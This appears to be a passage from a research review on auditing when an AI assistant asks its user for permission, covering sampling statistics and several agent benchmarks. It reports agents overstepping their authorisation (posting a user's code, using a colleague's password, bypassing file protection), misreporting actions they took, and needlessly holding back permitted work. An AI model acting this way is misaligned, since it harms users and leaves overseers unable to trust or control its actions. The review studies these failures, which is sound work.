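A developer can get more from the same 300 answers by deciding in advance which misses matter most. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions were high-stakes, such as payments, deletions and messages to clients, and the other 9,500 were routine. A plain random sample would contain only about 15 of the high-stakes actions. The developer could instead check 200 high-stakes actions and 100 routine ones. If 30 of the 40 actions that the assistant caught were high-stakes and the user again says yes to nothing, the two samples give these limits, each with 95% confidence:

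| | Plain sample | Weighted towards high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions checked, of 500 | 15 | 200 |
| Most high-stakes actions missed | about 90 | 5 |
| Lowest share of high-stakes actions caught | 25% | 86% |
| Routine actions checked, of 9,500 | 285 | 100 |
| Most routine actions missed | about 100 | about 280 |

The weighted sample shows that the assistant caught most of the high-stakes actions the user wanted to see, which the plain sample could not show. But the developer knows less about routine actions, where a miss does less harm.

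When the user says yes to some actions, the developer has to weight the answers, as SOS does. Each high-stakes answer represents 500/200 = 2.5 actions, and each routine answer represents 9,500/100 = 95. If the user says yes to six high-stakes actions and one routine one, the estimated number of misses is 6 × 2.5 + 1 × 95 = 110. Without the weights, the estimate would be 7/300 of the 10,000 actions, or about 233.

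Weighting can also make the estimate of total misses more precise if most misses are in the group that the developer checks more often. Suppose the assistant missed 50 high-stakes actions and ten routine ones. Estimates from a plain sample of 300 actions would average 60, with a standard deviation of about 44. Checking 100 high-stakes and 200 routine actions would give the same average with a standard deviation of about 25. Webber notes that this kind of sampling helps when the groups have different rates, and more so if the larger samples go to groups whose rates are neither very low nor very high.

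The developer can use the same answers to judge the ranking. If the six missed high-stakes actions scored just below the threshold, a slightly lower threshold would have caught them. If their scores were among the lowest, the policy misjudges that kind of action, and a threshold low enough to catch them would mean asking about nearly everything. With the weights, the developer can also estimate the policy's AUC and how many of the actions the user cared about would have been among the 100 questions under a different ranking.

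### Cases that differ in one detail

An audit takes weeks and covers only the situations that came up for one user. Benchmarks let researchers compare many models on the same prepared cases, but someone other than the user decides the right answers.

Pochampally built *DelegationBench* from 156 short scenarios, and ten models judged each one five times. Most scenarios belong to 48 matched pairs, 12 for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the user can undo it, and whether other people will see it. The other 60 include cases with a missing fact, reworded versions of earlier scenarios, and cases that combine alarming words with harmless actions.

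After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule to test whether agreement with people is a good enough measure. The rule requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing facts. Otherwise, it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the user's instruction, and acts if none does. It matched the annotators' majority choice in 69.1% of scenarios, beating eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models' rates of acting moved in the expected direction in 22 to 34 pairs. Even the model that agreed most with the annotators, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, acted equally often in both versions of each of the 12 pairs about stakes.

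An asking policy could pass an audit by relying on a superficial cue. If most of a user's risky actions during the audit are deletions, a policy that asks about actions containing the word "delete" will do well until the user starts a project where the risky actions are payments. A developer can check for this by changing one detail of a logged action, such as the recipient or the amount, and seeing whether the policy's decision changes.

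A change of decision isn't always correct. The annotators' votes moved in the expected direction in only 20 of the 48 pairs. In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility, something else also changed, such as whether the task could succeed.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks to score correctness directly. Each of its 263 pairs has a task that an agent should complete and a version with one change that should make it stop, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts and one that always refuses both score zero. An agent that decides at random whether to act averages at most 25%.

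The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models went ahead correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but stopped in only 59.1% of the tasks that called for it. Models better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping. Stopping here includes refusing and asking for a missing fact, so the results are only partly about permission.

### Wording and written rules

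Pochampally also presented 48 of the scenarios in five formats with the same meaning, including a menu of options, a shorter version and an open question. Changing the format shifted how often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act by at most 4.2 percentage points, but the shift for GPT-OSS-20B was as large as 52.5 points. If a developer used a model in place of the user in an audit, the estimated number of misses could therefore depend heavily on how the developer worded the question. Varying the order of the four options brought every model's answers closer to the annotators' votes, though only barely for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

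Three of the models applied written rules almost perfectly. Their six errors on these rules were all needless questions, prompted by mentions of a legal hold or a review that the rules did not cover. None of the three attempted an unauthorised action in 17 further decisions adapted from a retail benchmark.

### Judging an action and taking it

Most tests show a model a proposed action and ask what it would do. Pochampally also gave the ten models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing them the proposed action. Every model asked for permission less often than it had when judging the same scenarios:

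| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the most cautious of the ten models as a judge but the second least cautious as an agent. A developer who chose it as an agent because it judged cautiously would not have got the caution they expected.

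The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the two settings differ in several ways. When acting, the models had to work out the action themselves and answer in a different format, and the instructions never mentioned permission. A separate checker that judges each proposed action is closer to the setting in the first column, so the drop may matter less for a checker than for an agent that decides when to ask.

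An agent's description of what it did can also be wrong. In 115 runs of *AgentAbstain* (2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped), the agent took the action and then told the user it had held back. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent held back without telling the user that it had stopped or why. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. These results are a strong reason to build the audit log from the tool calls rather than the agent's reports.

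### Acting too freely or holding back too much

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their instructions. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. For each case, the researchers recorded the instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions were not allowed. In one case, the user asked an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, and the agent posted the user's code in a forum reply.

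The researchers turned the cases into 286 simulated tasks and ran each with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents overreached, acting outside their instructions, in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The rate was 19.1% among completed runs, so completing a task was no sign that the agent had stayed within its instructions. More reasoning made almost no difference. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures in the agent's work led to more overreach (23.5%) than hidden malicious instructions did (17.6%). More than a third of the overreach occurred in tasks where it caused no direct harm, so a checker that looked only for harm could have missed it.

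Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing the task overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overreach, because the runs in which an agent asked may have differed in other ways. The simulated user refused any out-of-bounds action that an agent proposed, so an agent that asked and still overreached must have asked about something else, acted before asking, or ignored the answer. A developer therefore can't assume that the right action reached the user just because the agent asked a question.

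AuthorizationBench counts only the out-of-bounds actions that the researchers listed for each task, so it may miss others, and it doesn't measure needless questions. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) measures both kinds of error. It describes 106 moments when a workplace agent is about to act, and a model decides whether the action should proceed or wait for a person. Proceeding is correct in 56 cases and waiting in 50. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models held back 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded and allowed 1.0% of those that should have waited.

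Many of the needless holds occurred when a harmless action resembled a famous mistake. In one scenario, based on an Australian scandal, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the notices back. In the matching scenario, an agent is about to send one notice, and signed checks confirm that it is lawful and that the person owes the money. 24 of the 30 combinations wrongly held it back. Overall, the models were right 98.5% of the time on the cases based on real incidents and 63.8% on the harmless look-alikes.

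Some of these figures depend on whose labels the researchers use. Serdar and Mertayak wrote the main labels themselves, and the majority vote of three outside raters matched them in 87.7% of cases. With the raters' labels, the share of permitted actions that the models held back rose to 41.1%, but the gap between the real incidents and the look-alikes shrank from about 35 percentage points to about four. So the finding that models hold back too much is fairly robust in these scenarios, but it is much less certain that they do so because they are reacting to familiar mistakes. The set of models dates from June 2026.

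The four benchmarks point in different directions:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Who decided the right answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelegationBench | Judged proposed actions, then carried out some of the tasks | Three students | Acted against the majority in 20% to 59% of the cases for holding back, and held back in 19% to 29% of those for acting |
| AuthorizationBench | Carried out tasks | The researchers, from documented cases | Exceeded the instructions in 19.2% of runs |
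| SteerBench-Work | Judged proposed actions | The benchmark's authors | Held back 28.1% of permitted actions and allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones |
| AgentAbstain | Carried out tasks | An automated process, with people checking a sample | Stopped in 59.1% of the tasks where they should have |

The models often did too much in both benchmarks where they only carried out tasks, but mostly did too little in *SteerBench-Work*, where they judged a described action with the evidence laid out. This difference fits the drop in questions that Pochampally found, but the benchmarks also contain very different cases. A developer can't tell from a score on one of them whether an assistant asks its own user too much or too little.

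### Testing rare situations

Random sampling is a poor way to study very rare events. If an assistant changes the access rights to a client's files twice a month, even a weighted audit may include only a few such changes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes another way to test such cases, which is to cut a real coding session short and have a language model continue it, playing both the user and the tools. The model steers the session towards a chosen situation, such as one in which the agent's password fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file.

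Lim and Neo continued 100 sessions into each of three situations with three agents, for 900 audits. To measure realism, they had another model compare each transcript with a real session and pick the more realistic one. It picked the continued sessions 42% of the time and the original ones 43%, but sessions that a model had invented from scratch only 29%. No agent said outright that it was in a test. Whether an agent overstepped depended more on the situation than on the model. In one or more of the situations almost every agent overstepped, while agents used the colleague's password in only one to six of every 100 sessions. When a written project rule forbade bypassing file protection, two of the agents stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

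A developer could continue a user's own logged sessions in the same way and check whether the assistant asks before it changes access rights. The user would still need to say whether they wanted to be asked.

### Whose answers count

The annotators for *DelegationBench* were three unpaid computer-science students, and they agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. All three gave the same answer in 79 of the 156 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 matched one annotator's choices 53% of the time and another's 78%. If those two students had been users of the same assistant, it would have served one much better than the other. A score based on the majority would have hidden that difference, so an audit needs each user's own answers about what they wanted to see.

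Hindsight can bias the user's answers. A good outcome can make a user forget that they wanted to check an action, and a complaint can make them think they wanted to check one when they didn't. Hiding the outcome helps only if the user hasn't already heard about it. A developer can estimate the bias by comparing the audit with the assistant's random questions, which the user answers before the action runs. If users say they want to review 2% of supplier emails beforehand but only 0.5% afterwards, the audit may be missing most of the emails they wanted to review because of hindsight.

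Users can also overstate what they wanted to review, because saying yes in an audit takes no effort. A user who would resent being interrupted about a calendar change might still say afterwards that they would have liked to see it. The developer could give the user the same limit as the assistant, for instance by showing 40 actions and asking which two were worth a minute each. The answers would also show which actions the user would have ranked first.

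Some users won't understand some of the actions they are shown. If the user says "no" to 290 of the 300 actions and "can't tell" to ten, the developer shouldn't count the ten as approvals. Counting them as misses would raise the estimate from zero to 333 actions. The true number is probably between the two, and the developer should report both. If many of the "can't tell" answers are about one tool, asking the user about that tool may not help much until the assistant explains it better.

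Finally, an audit works only if the user reads each action carefully, and users sometimes approve prompts without reading them. People in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds per prompt with the clearest prompts. At that rate, reviewing 300 actions would take two and three-quarter hours. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's main results assume that reviewers label every item correctly. If a tired user recognises only half of the actions they would have wanted to see, finding none in the sample allows for about 200 misses instead of 100. Spreading the audit over 50 days, at about three minutes a day, should help.

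A few planted problems, like those described earlier, would show roughly how closely the user reads the audit. A developer who knows the smallest share of problems the reviewer would catch can adjust Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's limit on misses to account for it. But as before, a user who catches five of ten planted problems might be catching as few as 19% of all problems, in which case the assistant could have missed more than 500 of the 10,000 actions.
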